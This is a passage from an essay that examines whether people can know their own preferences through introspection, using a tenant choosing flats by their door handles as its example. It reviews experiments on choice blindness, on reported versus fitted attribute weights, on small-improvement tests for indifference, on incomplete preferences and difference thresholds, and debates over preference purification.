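*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, makes a related objection. It distinguishes the process of deciding from its causes, and argues that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper could be fully aware of comparing two pairs and still not know why the second seemed better. That defends introspection, but it doesn't help the tenant much if she wants to know whether handles were among the causes.

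Unlike the door handles, which come with the flat, position on a display is not a feature of the stockings. A shopper would own the same thing whichever pair she took, so her preference could ignore position completely even though position affected her choice. She was wrong about what affected her choice, but not necessarily about how she ranks outcomes. For the tenant, the equivalent of position is the order in which she views the flats.

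Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for the denials is more worrying for her. They think people who explain their choices often rely on a theory about what would be a sensible reason, and rarely on a memory of what happened. In another experiment, 152 students read versions of a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the scene's impact. Students who read the scene without it predicted almost the same effect, which suggests that both groups were using the same theory about what moves readers.

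If the tenant answers in this way, she will deny that handles influence her simply because they seem a silly reason to turn down a flat. Her denial would be no evidence about her preference, since she would give it whether or not handles influenced her. However, Nisbett and Wilson chose their experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong, so the results don't show how often people are wrong in general. They also admit that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

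Nakajima and colleagues describe two attempts to repeat the stocking result. One had mixed results, and in the other, which used athletic socks, people favoured the right only when they were in a hurry. Nicholas Christenfeld found that shoppers in Californian supermarkets took 71% of items from the middle two of four identical rows. Nakajima and colleagues found a small preference for the right in Japanese supermarkets, where shoppers took 29% of items from the right-most of four rows and 21% from the left-most.

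An earlier experiment by Nakajima suggests that reaching may explain part of this. The researchers put a blood-pressure cuff on one arm of each participant, supposedly for monitoring, so that people picked items from a shelf with the other hand. Those using their right hand took 62% of items from the right-most row, and those using their left took 63% from the left-most. So position can affect choices, though the direction of the effect varies. But the supermarket researchers only counted missing items and didn't ask shoppers for reasons, so we can't tell from their results whether shoppers would again deny the effect.

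### Swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) devised a way to catch individuals giving false explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

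Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and pairs of faces that looked quite different, the rate was at most 27%. Counting swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, participants detected at most 26% overall. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, so they had kept some information about it even though they did not object to the swap.

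Later experiments have mostly found that participants detect few swaps at the time and report many more afterwards. In a computerised replication in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 32 participants noticed 16.9% of swaps immediately, but by the end three-quarters of them had reported at least one of their five. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people who had to identify a face detected 18.9% of swaps at once and 60.9% at some point. Facial expression also affected detection in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, where participants eventually detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones.

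### What a missed swap shows about preference

Suppose the tenant chooses a flat with steel handles, the agent shows her round one with brass handles, and she says nothing. We can't conclude from her silence that she doesn't care about the difference, because she might have noticed and kept quiet, forgotten which handles she chose, or never looked.

A participant could easily stay quiet about a swap out of trust, because when she is handed a photograph just after pointing at one, she has good reason to think it is the one she chose. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice more swaps than they report. They ran the task on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials, and measured participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected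 pairs.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not reported, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Their pupils also widened at unreported swaps. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps at the time, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted making up reasons for the picture in front of them. Other participants had suspected that they had pressed the wrong key.

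A second experiment with black-and-white faces gave weaker evidence. Its 23 participants later identified only 20 of 68 unreported swaps, but they also failed to identify nearly half of the swaps they had reported, presumably because many had forgotten the faces. Their pupils again widened at swaps they did not report.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment showed the effect was real and that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. People may find it harder to suspect a photograph that someone has just handed them than a picture on a screen, so Grassi's percentages may not apply to the card trick. But they still show that whether people speak up is a poor measure of what they notice.

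Poor memory does not fully explain why people miss changes to their own ratings. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate the likeability of 20 faces from 1 to 10. The researchers secretly changed three of each person's ratings by three points, then asked for reasons for the ratings. Participants detected about 41% of the changes. They later recalled their original ratings exactly 46% of the time, whether or not the researchers had altered them. Even for changes they had missed, they recalled the original rating 43% of the time. They gave the false rating as their own in less than 3% of cases.

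Sagana and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have rated the faces again instead of remembering their first ratings. That would still be evidence against indifference, because a new rating that matches the first suggests that the preference persisted. But the alteration had some effect, since people's errors tended to be in its direction.

Inattention could explain why people miss a change even when they have a preference about what changed. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, analysed what people said when they failed to notice that a financial product had been swapped. In about 62% of the responses, people kept to their original preference, while 20% implied a substantial change. Someone who keeps arguing for the pension she chose while looking at a different one hasn't read the new one carefully, but she still has a preference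 between them.

Some missed swaps probably reflect weak preferences. In both of Grassi's experiments, people were less likely to report a swap when they had been less confident in their choice. Some said the two pictures were about equally good, or seemed to change their minds when they saw the other one. But making a choice more personally relevant does not always help people notice a swap. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents immediately detected 11.1% of swaps in choices that were highly relevant to them and 9.5% in less relevant ones.

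People can also notice a change without caring about it. The tenant might remark that the handles are now brass and be just as happy with them. So neither a remark nor silence is strong evidence about whether she cares. Telling her about the change and asking whether she wants the steel handles back would be more informative.

### Comparing reported and fitted weights

Morris, Carlson and colleagues used a different method, with no tricks or hidden influences. They listed the features of each option in a table, recorded many choices, and tested whether people could say how much each feature had mattered. Their five studies had 1,144 participants after exclusions, of whom 723 made choices and 421 watched someone else's.

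Each chooser made 100 choices between two options described by nine attributes. In Studies 1A and 1B, the options were imaginary homes to rent. Everyone in 1A saw the same pairs, while each person in 1B saw a different set. Study 2 used real films, and choosers had to watch the trailer of one of the films they chose. In every study, they had to wait seven seconds before making each choice. They were told to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

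Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to completely. They also ticked the attributes they had cared about and named the most important one. Morris and colleagues combined these answers into one reported weight per attribute, because someone who used only one attribute would describe her weights differently from someone who balanced several.

To get the fitted weights, they used a model in which the value of an option is

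V = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉,

where each a is the option's score on an attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is a weight between −1 and 1. The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where β measures how consistently the person takes the option with the higher value. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality 0.20. If home A scores 0.5 higher on size and 0.5 lower on its kitchen, and the other attributes are equal, its value is higher by 0.275. With β = 4, the person chooses it 75% of the time.

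People often use shortcuts, so Morris and colleagues also fitted simpler versions of the model. In one, a person considers only a single attribute. In another, a person considers several attributes but gives them equal weight. A person might also register only which option is better on an attribute, not by how much. Combining these shortcuts with the full model gives six possible methods. Morris and colleagues averaged the fitted weights across the six, counting methods that explained the choices better more heavily. When they ran the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, it recovered those weights almost perfectly.

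For each person, they calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Study | Choices | Average correlation | Excluding people who used one attribute | Excluding attributes with a reported weight near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
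| 1B | Homes, new pairs for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 2 | Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, compared with 15% of those choosing films. A person who chooses by size alone and reports this has a correlation of 1, so these people raise the average. Correctly reporting which attributes were ignored can raise it too. Suppose someone's fitted weights are 0.8 for size, 0.4 for the kitchen and zero for the other seven attributes. If she swaps the first two weights but reports the seven zeros correctly, her correlation is still 0.75.

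The last two columns of the table show that these effects account for only a small part of the result. Morris and colleagues repeated the analysis using only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, and found average correlations of 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42. People choosing homes knew a lot about the attributes they had used, and people choosing films knew somewhat less.

They were less accurate in describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's answers to questionnaires about their self-insight did not predict it. So the tenant can't learn much about her accuracy from her feeling that she knows her own mind.

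### Observers and experts

Choosers could have inferred their weights from their own choices, without introspection. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with a chooser from Study 1A or Study 2. The observer saw the same 100 pairs, learned which option the chooser had taken, and had to click on it to continue. The observer then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Unlike the choosers, observers received a bonus for accuracy.

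The choosers still did better than the observers, whose average correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. For homes, choosers' reports explained about twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as observers' reports did, and for films about five times as much. A letting office with a complete record of the tenant's choices would be in the observers' position, so these results suggest that the tenant would know more about her weights than the office would.

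These experiments do not prove that a person's advantage over observers comes from introspection. Someone choosing a flat might instead remember earlier flat hunts, or have a theory about herself, such as that she hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues found that choosers with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they resembled their chooser in age and other demographic characteristics. These findings make both explanations less likely, but a person's private theory about herself may have little to do with her demographics.

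Observers' scores also show how much people can learn without introspection. For homes, observers got most of the way to the choosers' accuracy just by watching the choices. Nisbett and Wilson had argued that if people explain their behaviour no better than observers do, we need not suppose they have special access to its causes. In the new results the choosers did do better than observers, which answers that challenge, at least for choices of this kind.

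They also surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The mean prediction was 0.44, while the actual results were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three people predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, with an average prediction of 0.32. But the group predicted that 36% of people would report their method correctly, on average, which was almost exactly right.

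### When someone reports a weight of zero

High correlations are weaker evidence for a claim like "I don't care about the handles". Suppose someone's fitted weights are 0.9 for size, 0.6 for the commute, 0.1 for the handles and zero for six other attributes. She reports every weight correctly except the one for the handles, which she reports as zero. The correlation between her reported and fitted weights is above 0.99, even though she is wrong about the handles.

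The more relevant figure is how often an attribute that people reported ignoring had a fitted weight of zero. Morris and colleagues do not give that figure in the main text. Other researchers could calculate it from the published raw data, but they would have to decide how small a fitted weight counts as zero.

A hundred choices are too few to distinguish a small weight from no weight at all. Suppose the handles have a weight of 0.05, β is 4, and the two homes in every pair are otherwise equally good, which makes the effect as easy as possible to detect. The person will choose the home with the better handles about 55% of the time. But someone who ignores handles has about an 18% chance of choosing that home at least 55 times out of 100 by luck. In the actual experiment the homes also differed in other ways, which makes a small weight even harder to detect. The fitting procedure also favours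 simple models unless the data clearly require a complicated one, so it can assign a weight of almost zero to an attribute that matters slightly.

People in the experiment could truly give an attribute zero weight as a shortcut, even if they cared about it. It is hard to believe that half of the people choosing homes would be indifferent between a terrible kitchen and an excellent one if the homes were the same size. They were making 100 hypothetical choices, and deciding by one attribute saved effort. Morris and colleagues made the two homes in every pair differ substantially on every attribute, so people who chose by size never had to choose between homes of equal size, where the kitchen could have affected their decision.

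Another of their questions comes closer to testing the preference. From Study 1B onwards, they asked participants which of two imagined options they would prefer if the only difference was one step on a single attribute, such as bad versus very bad traffic. They used the answers only to establish whether more of the attribute was good or bad. But if someone chose 100 homes by size alone and then said she would prefer the better kitchen, other things being equal, her answer would show that her preference does not ignore kitchens.

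The model also gives each attribute a single weight, so it can miss the effect of handles that matter only in some kitchens, though Morris and colleagues found no sign that such interactions were strong. Researchers face the same problems when they study survey respondents who say they ignored an attribute and language models that report how much weight they give each attribute.

### A food experiment with 27 choices

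A recent student thesis seems to contradict Morris and colleagues. In *What You Bring to the Table*, Farber (2026) had 471 people choose between two foods 27 times, with the foods varying on nine attributes, and then rank the attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, while random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. Farber concludes that people have limited awareness of how they choose food.

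The 27 choices amount to only three per attribute, and Morris and colleagues had found by simulation that they needed many more to measure individual weights accurately. If Farber's analysis often picked the wrong top attribute, people could know which attribute mattered most to them and still give an answer that didn't match the analysis.

The effect of such errors is easy to estimate. Let k be the probability that a person correctly names her most important attribute, and m the probability that the analysis correctly identifies it. If mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other eight attributes, the two will match with probability

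km + (1 − k)(1 − m)/8.

If people are right 80% of the time and the analysis is right half the time, the match rate should be about 41%. For the rate to be as low as 12.9% with people still right 80% of the time, the analysis would have to be right only about 13% of the time, hardly better than guessing. So if people had good self-knowledge, moderate noise would not be enough to explain the result.

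For some people, 27 choices are enough. If someone always takes the sweeter food, and sweetness differs in every pair, her choices will almost certainly show that sweetness matters most to her. The top attribute is harder to identify when people balance several attributes of similar importance or choose inconsistently. Many participants may have done so, since Farber could not classify 53.8% of them as using any systematic strategy. If these participants chose more or less at random, they had no stable top attribute to report. Participants may also have ranked what matters to them in food generally, which could differ from what they used in these choices. The thesis is therefore a reason to doubt that Morris's results extend to every kind of choice, but weak evidence that people lack insight into their food preferences.

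### Why old and new results differ

Older studies also compared reported and fitted weights directly, and many found low agreement. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation was only 0.34. People in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones. Some may have misunderstood the question. For example, a stockbroker asked how important a company's earnings are might say how well earnings predict share prices, when the researchers want to know how much earnings influenced her own selections.

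Studies that asked in other ways have found more self-knowledge. In one experiment that Newell and Shanks review, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they looked at bar charts of the weights fitted to 12 doctors' decisions, including their own, and picked the three they thought most like their own. They included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Perhaps people can recognise a pattern of weights they would struggle to put into numbers.

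Earlier researchers also usually assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants did this. If a researcher fits that model to someone who chooses by a single attribute, that person's accurate report can look mistaken.

The largest difference from the stocking experiment is in what people had to report. Nisbett and Wilson asked about an influence that nobody had pointed out and that made no sense as a reason for choosing stockings. Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that participants had just seen listed 100 times, all sensible reasons for choosing a home or a film. People can be good at reporting how they used the information in front of them and still miss influences they would never have thought of.

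Door handles could belong to either group. If a listing has a row for them, the tenant can see whether she uses it, and if she says she doesn't, that is reasonable evidence that handles have little weight in her choices. But most listings have no such row, so she learns about the handles by opening doors. If a stiff one leaves her with a vague sense that the flat is badly kept, she may say she turned it down because of the upkeep and sincerely deny that she cares about handles.

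## Small improvements as a test for indifference

Listings seldom mention door handles, so a record of the tenant's choices may never show whether she cares about them. A letting agent can ask her to compare two flats, A and B, which might differ only in having steel or brass handles. If she says she doesn't mind which she gets, he can take €10 a month off A's rent and ask again. If she was indifferent, she will now prefer A. If she still has no preference, then "I don't mind" did not mean that she was indifferent.

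### Why the test works

The tenant prefers the cheaper version, A⁺, to A because it is the same flat for less money. The test assumes one form of transitivity, that if she prefers A⁺ to A and ranks A exactly equal to B, she prefers A⁺ to B. She does not prefer A⁺ to B, so she does not rank A and B exactly equal.

The idea goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). Savage notes that someone forced to choose between two options she regards as equivalent still has to take one, so a single choice does not reveal a preference. As a test, he suggests adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one option. He also considers asking the person whether she followed a definite feeling or chose haphazardly, but finds this especially objectionable. He thinks that, at least in principle, decisions rather than answers to introspective questions should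 determine what someone prefers.

Savage admits that his test begs the question to some extent, because the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. Suppose the tenant prefers B by €5 a month. The €10 discount will still make her take A, and the agent will wrongly conclude that she was indifferent. He can do better by also trying the discount on B. If €10 tips her towards whichever flat it is on, and she notices every difference in value, then she values neither flat at over €10 a month more than the other. Smaller discounts give a tighter bound but never prove an exact tie, although a discount that fails to tip her does prove that she was not indifferent.

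Philosophers have been more interested in cases that fail the test. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa described a woman who prefers $1,500 to $1,000 but ranks neither sum above or below her virtue. Joseph Raz compared successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and took failures of this kind to show that two options are incomparable. Ruth Chang compared careers in corporate law and philosophy, and argued that adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary need not make law the better career. But she concluded that such careers are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

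Hare (2010) calls this attitude "insensitive to mild sweetening". Someone with this attitude has no preference between A and B. She prefers a slightly improved A to A, and a slightly improved B to B, but still has no preference between the improved A and B, or between the improved B and A. Hare notes that she may feel tortured ambivalence, which is very different from the tenant's lack of concern about handles.

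Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, runs the argument in the other direction, starting from the assumption that preferences are complete. If the tenant ranks neither flat above the other, she must then rank them equally, and her reaction to the discount shows that her preferences are not transitive. Her answers alone do not show whether to give up completeness or transitivity. This matters little for the test if indifference means a tie that any improvement would break, since her preference is plainly not a tie of that kind. But someone who uses "indifference" for a looser kind of tie can consistently say that she is still indifferent.

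### Trying the test on people

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) gave this test to people recruited online. They asked 99 of them to compare successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and 42 said that neither was better. When they added two extra holidays to the law career, 33 of the 42 (79%) still said so. Another group compared jobs at two similar law firms. Of those who had ranked neither firm above the other, only about 10% still did so after one firm added the holidays, and 85% preferred that firm.

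The test also requires the bonus to be an improvement. Only 20 of the 33 people who had resisted the holidays said that a law career with the holidays was better than the same career without them. So fewer than half of the original 42 gave the full set of answers that rules out indifference. The other 13 may have thought the holidays too trivial to count, in which case their resistance doesn't rule it out.

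Reuter and Messerli found the same problem in a later paper, *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice* (2017). They asked people to name two drinks, two events or two university courses that they could not rank, then offered a 5% discount on one. Of the 64 people across the three groups who remained undecided, only 26 said that the discounted option was better than the same option at full price. But when the researchers asked 103 other people only that question, between 85% and 91% said that the discounted option was better.

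People who have just said that neither option is better, even with the bonus, may repeat that answer out of inattention or a wish to be consistent. The letting agent should therefore ask the tenant whether A would be better if it were €10 cheaper, and should do so before mentioning B or on another day.

Some philosophers have suggested a different test, saying that people will happily toss a coin between equal options but find this inappropriate when a choice is hard. Reuter and Messerli found no such difference. Among people choosing courses, 52% of those who had resisted the discount accepted a coin toss, compared with 56% of those it had swayed. The figures were 53% and 64% for drinks, and 79% and 75% for events. The tenant's willingness to let a coin decide between brass and steel is therefore poor evidence that she is indifferent.

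### Three explanations for a failed test

Suppose the tenant agrees that €10 off the rent improves A but, even with the discount, still has no preference between A and B. Her preference may be incomplete. On some of the trade-offs between looks and ease that she finds acceptable, A is worth €60 a month more than B, and on others it is worth €60 less. A €10 discount is too small to make A better on all of them, which would require a discount of more than €60.

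She may instead have a complete preference that she does not know. Suppose she thinks A could be worth anything from €100 a month less than B to €100 more, with every figure equally likely. The discount raises the probability that she prefers A from 50% to only 55%, so she can still reasonably say she doesn't know. Messerli and Reuter doubt that this explains their results, because they find it implausible that most people would fail to introspect their preference a second time, after the bonus. But we should expect a second failure if the uncertainty is large compared with the bonus.

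How she chooses may help to show whether she is uncertain or her preference is incomplete. If she is merely uncertain and wants the best result on average, she should take A, because the discount adds €10 to its expected value and nothing offsets it. If her preference is incomplete, she can take either flat without going against her ranking. Living in both flats for a while should also help if she is uncertain, because she has something to discover, but more facts may not help if her attitudes leave the trade-off open.

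The test can also fail if the improvement is below her difference threshold, meaning it is too small for her to notice. This is unlikely with rents, since anybody can read that €890 is less than €900. But if the improvement to A were a slightly quieter street instead of a discount, she might not notice it.

| Explanation | Is A with the bonus better than A without it? | What should end the deadlock |
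|---|---|---|
| Incomplete preference | Yes | A bonus that outweighs every trade-off she accepts, or a decision about how to trade |
| Unknown complete preference | Yes | Evidence about what she wants, leading to the same answer each time |
| Difference threshold | She may not notice that it is | A closer comparison, or several small differences added together |

Messerli and Reuter asked 71 people who could not rank careers in law and architecture how many extra holidays would decide their choice. The average answer was about nine. The researchers argue that if the careers were strictly incomparable, only the appeal of the holidays could determine the choice, so people who value holidays more should need fewer. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how much people valued holidays and how many they needed, and conclude that the careers are roughly comparable.

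That is suggestive at best. With 71 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.17, so the study could easily have missed a moderate negative relationship. The answer scale also stopped at 21 holidays, which made it hard for participants to say that no number would be enough. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* explores versions of the argument with much larger improvements. If even €500 off the rent left the tenant undecided, a difference threshold would be a very unlikely explanation.

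### Experiments with real payments

Savage saw the appeal of allowing gaps in a ranking, since they could express feelings of indecision. He guessed that the idea would prove unproductive, but added that only "an enthusiastic exploration" could settle the question. Economists have since studied the idea in laboratory experiments where people's answers affect what they earn.

One approach is to charge people for putting off a decision. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) describes an experiment with 75 choices between lotteries, in which participants could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one of the 75 choices at random and played out the lottery the participant had picked. Anyone who had deferred that choice had to make it then and lost 0.5 euros or pounds. An indifferent person has no reason to risk the fee, because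 she can pick any of the lotteries she ranks equal. But someone who expects to work out her preference by the end of the session might well risk it, so a deferral does not prove that her preference is incomplete.

Another approach lets people express indifference directly. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) allows participants to choose several items from a menu. If they choose all of them, they receive one at random and pay nothing extra. A person who ranks all the items equally therefore has no incentive to hide it.

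Deferrals can fit a consistent pattern. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) considers people who did not fit the standard model of rational choice because they sometimes deferred. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences better explained the behaviour of most of them. In that model, a person chooses when she prefers one option to all the others and otherwise defers.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, had people choose between gambles for money and used the choices to estimate each person's preferences. They paid people according to the estimates, not the choices, which gave everyone a reason to answer accurately. They found that 39% of participants expressed incomplete preferences, which were distinct from indifference. The level of incompleteness was about the same among people who were certain of their beliefs about the odds, and when the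 experimenters stated the odds. Nielsen and Rigotti therefore attribute most of the incompleteness to imprecise tastes.

Their result makes it harder to explain the gaps by ignorance of the facts. If people hesitated only because they were unsure of the odds, stating the odds should have removed most of the hesitation. But the result does not rule out that people have precise tastes they cannot identify by introspection.

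In the first experiment of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), about half of the participants made choices that conflict with models combining complete preferences with certainty independence. Certainty independence is, roughly, the assumption that mixing two options with the same sure payment never changes which is better. The second experiment distinguished models that drop certainty independence from models that drop completeness. About half of the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. In that model, a person ranks one prospect above another only if it is better on every view of the odds that she takes seriously. Cettolin and Riedl also rule out mistakes and intransitive indifference as explanations. A difference threshold would produce intransitive indifference, so it does not explain the pattern, at least for these choices.

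Economists call it deliberate randomisation when people choose to let chance decide. According to *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025), it has at least three sources: indifference, incomplete preferences and hedging. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and a person can bet on either colour. If she lets a fair coin choose the colour, she has exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains. She may therefore prefer the coin to either bet as a hedge, even though her preferences are complete.

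Halevy and colleagues designed a payment scheme that identifies which choices are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences, including ones that favour hedging. Some choices were inconsistent with the standard theory, in which people maximise expected utility using their own probabilities. Often, the more flexible models of complete preferences could not explain these choices either.

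Together the experiments give good reason to believe that incomplete preferences are common, at least for gambles. A tenant comparing handles is weighing looks against ease of use rather than judging unknown odds, so the percentages do not apply to her. But the agent would be wrong to dismiss incompleteness as a merely theoretical possibility when his €10 discount fails.

### Differences too small to register

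In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce published a model of preference with a built-in difference threshold. Each option x has a value u(x), and a person prefers x to y only if

u(x) > u(y) + 1.

The unit of value is chosen so that the threshold is 1. When the difference is 1 or less, she registers no preference.

Suppose the tenant likes plain steel handles, a flat has 12 of them, and each one replaced with an ornate handle lowers the flat's value by 0.2. She doesn't notice the 0.2 difference from replacing one handle. Replacing five makes a difference of 1.0, which still doesn't exceed the threshold. Replacing a sixth brings the difference to 1.2, and she now prefers the original flat.

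If the agent tests one handle at a time, he will find a tie every time, whichever handle he replaces, however many others are already ornate and whatever the kitchen is like. After 300 such ties in randomly chosen flats, the bound on repeated ties would suggest that handles matter in less than about 1% of contexts, but they matter in every one. The bound assumed that the tenant's comparisons always match her ranking, and here they do not. A run of single-handle ties therefore does not show that her preference ignores handles. Replacing all 12 at once would lower the value by 2.4, and she would notice immediately.

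Comparison with a third flat can reveal even the effect of a single handle. Suppose flat A, with steel handles, is worth 1.1 more than flat B to the tenant, and she prefers A. Replacing one handle in A reduces the difference to 0.9, which is too small for her to have a preference. She notices no difference between the two versions of A, yet she prefers only one of them to B. If the two versions were equal in value, they would compare the same way with every other flat. Luce used such comparisons to recover a finer ranking than the one people report directly.

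van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, describe the same pattern in a music lover who finds two Bob Dylan concerts equally good. She prefers the second to a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, because Dylan sang one particular song that night, but she does not prefer the first. They show that if equality is transitive, she cannot rank the first concert against the opera. Their argument takes it as given that the concerts are equal. On Luce's model, the song may have made the second concert slightly better, by too little for her to register when she compares the two directly.

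To use this method, the agent could lower B's rent until the tenant just stops preferring A, then replace one handle in A and repeat the procedure. If €50 a month is worth one unit of value, B's rent should have to fall €10 less the second time. But people's thresholds vary from one occasion to the next, so the agent would have to repeat both measurements many times to detect such a small shift.

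Ignoring differences below the threshold can leave a person much worse off. In Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man has an implanted device with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial where it is or advance it by one, and he can never turn it back. Each advance increases his pain by a negligible amount and earns him $10,000. Every advance looks worth taking, but he can eventually reach settings so painful that he would give up his whole fortune to return to 0.

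He would presumably also advance by one setting for a much smaller payment. The small-improvement test would then show him as indifferent between any two neighbouring settings, although he is far from indifferent about pain. So even the bound from a passed test can be wrong when a person does not notice every difference.

The tenant could make the same mistake at a lower cost. Suppose a flat has 30 handles, including those on cupboards and windows, and the landlord takes €2 a month off the rent for each one she lets him replace with an ornate one. She notices the €2 but not each loss of 0.2, which is worth €10 a month to her. If she accepts every offer, she saves €60 a month in rent on a flat that has become worth €300 a month less to her. To avoid this, she should look at a flat with 30 ornate handles before accepting the first offer.

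### When there may be no exact preference to find

Luce's model gives every flat an exact value, even when the tenant can't detect small differences. Thoma's example of the ever more tasteful fixtures suggests that some desires are less precise than that. Thoma uses this point against *preference purification*, a project in economics that tries to recover consistent preferences from inconsistent choices.

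Thoma's argument starts from choices such as these:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

A tenant who prefers whichever flat has more advantages will choose D over C for its size and commute, E over D for its size and nature, and C over E for its commute and nature. Her preferences are circular, so a letting agent who charged a fee for each switch could keep collecting it. Economists who purify preferences treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and look for the stable ranking she would have without them. They use this ranking to measure how well off she is, or to steer her towards what she supposedly wants.

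Thoma grants that rationality requires the tenant to have consistent preferences, but it does not follow that one particular consistent ranking already represents her interests. Thoma calls this mistaken inference the *precision fallacy*. The tenant could break the circle by dropping any of the three preferences, and perhaps neither the rules of rationality nor her own desires determine which. An economist who assigns her an exact ranking anyway is settling a question she has left open.

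Savage's description of his own reactions fits this surprisingly well. Whenever he noticed that his preferences were circular, he felt uncomfortable and found it easy to reverse one of them. When he looked at the three together, he found that at least one was no longer a preference. He may have discovered a mistake, or he may have been making up his mind.

Defenders of purification can reply that each person does have a consistent inner ranking, but psychological biases distort it when they choose. Thoma accepts that this would avoid the fallacy, but finds such an "inner rational agent" implausible. It would mean that when the tenant's choices change with her mood, at least some of them go against her own better judgement, when often she may not have one.

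In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a similar objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who calls the idea of a latent preference psychologically ungrounded. Sugden reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies by appealing to the preferences people actually have after a nudge. But in one of their examples, a patient called Thomas will be happy with his decision about an operation whichever way he is nudged. If the tenant would be equally content with brass or steel after a month, her contentment does not show which she preferred beforehand, or whether she preferred either.

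A more modest defence is that many inconsistent choices are mistakes. Some economists model specific distortions and correct for them one at a time. This works well when the tenant can recognise the error, as when she took a flat with brass handles because the hall was too dark for her to see them. Thoma's argument applies only where the tenant's attitudes are vague or unsettled, and Thoma does not estimate how often that happens. The experiments on incomplete preferences suggest that it is not rare.

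Others, such as Lukas Beck, who draws on Hausman, accept that rationality leaves several rankings open and appeal to further reasons for choosing among them. An adviser might favour the tenant's health and recommend handles that are easy on the wrists. Thoma replies that this may be good advice, but the adviser is no longer just deferring to what the tenant wants. Thoma would want policymakers who do this to admit it and to put the choice of values under democratic control.

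One could also ask the tenant to settle the matter. Thoma thinks this is impractical for large populations, but it would be easy for one person and a set of door handles. The tenant's answer would then guide her later choices, though it might be a decision rather than a report of a preference she already had. Thoma argues that if the tenant settled the matter only in order to choose, and her desires remained vague, what is good for her could remain indeterminate too.

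Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed a framework that leaves such questions open. It ranks one option above another only when a person consistently prefers it across contexts, after setting aside choices that rest on identifiable mistakes such as a false belief. If the tenant picks steel one day and brass the next without any such mistake, the framework ranks neither above the other. A friend choosing a flat for her would do better to ask her, because €1 off the rent of the flat with brass would break a tie but may not be enough to decide between options when her preferences are unsettled.

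## Surveys in which people ignore an attribute or a quantity

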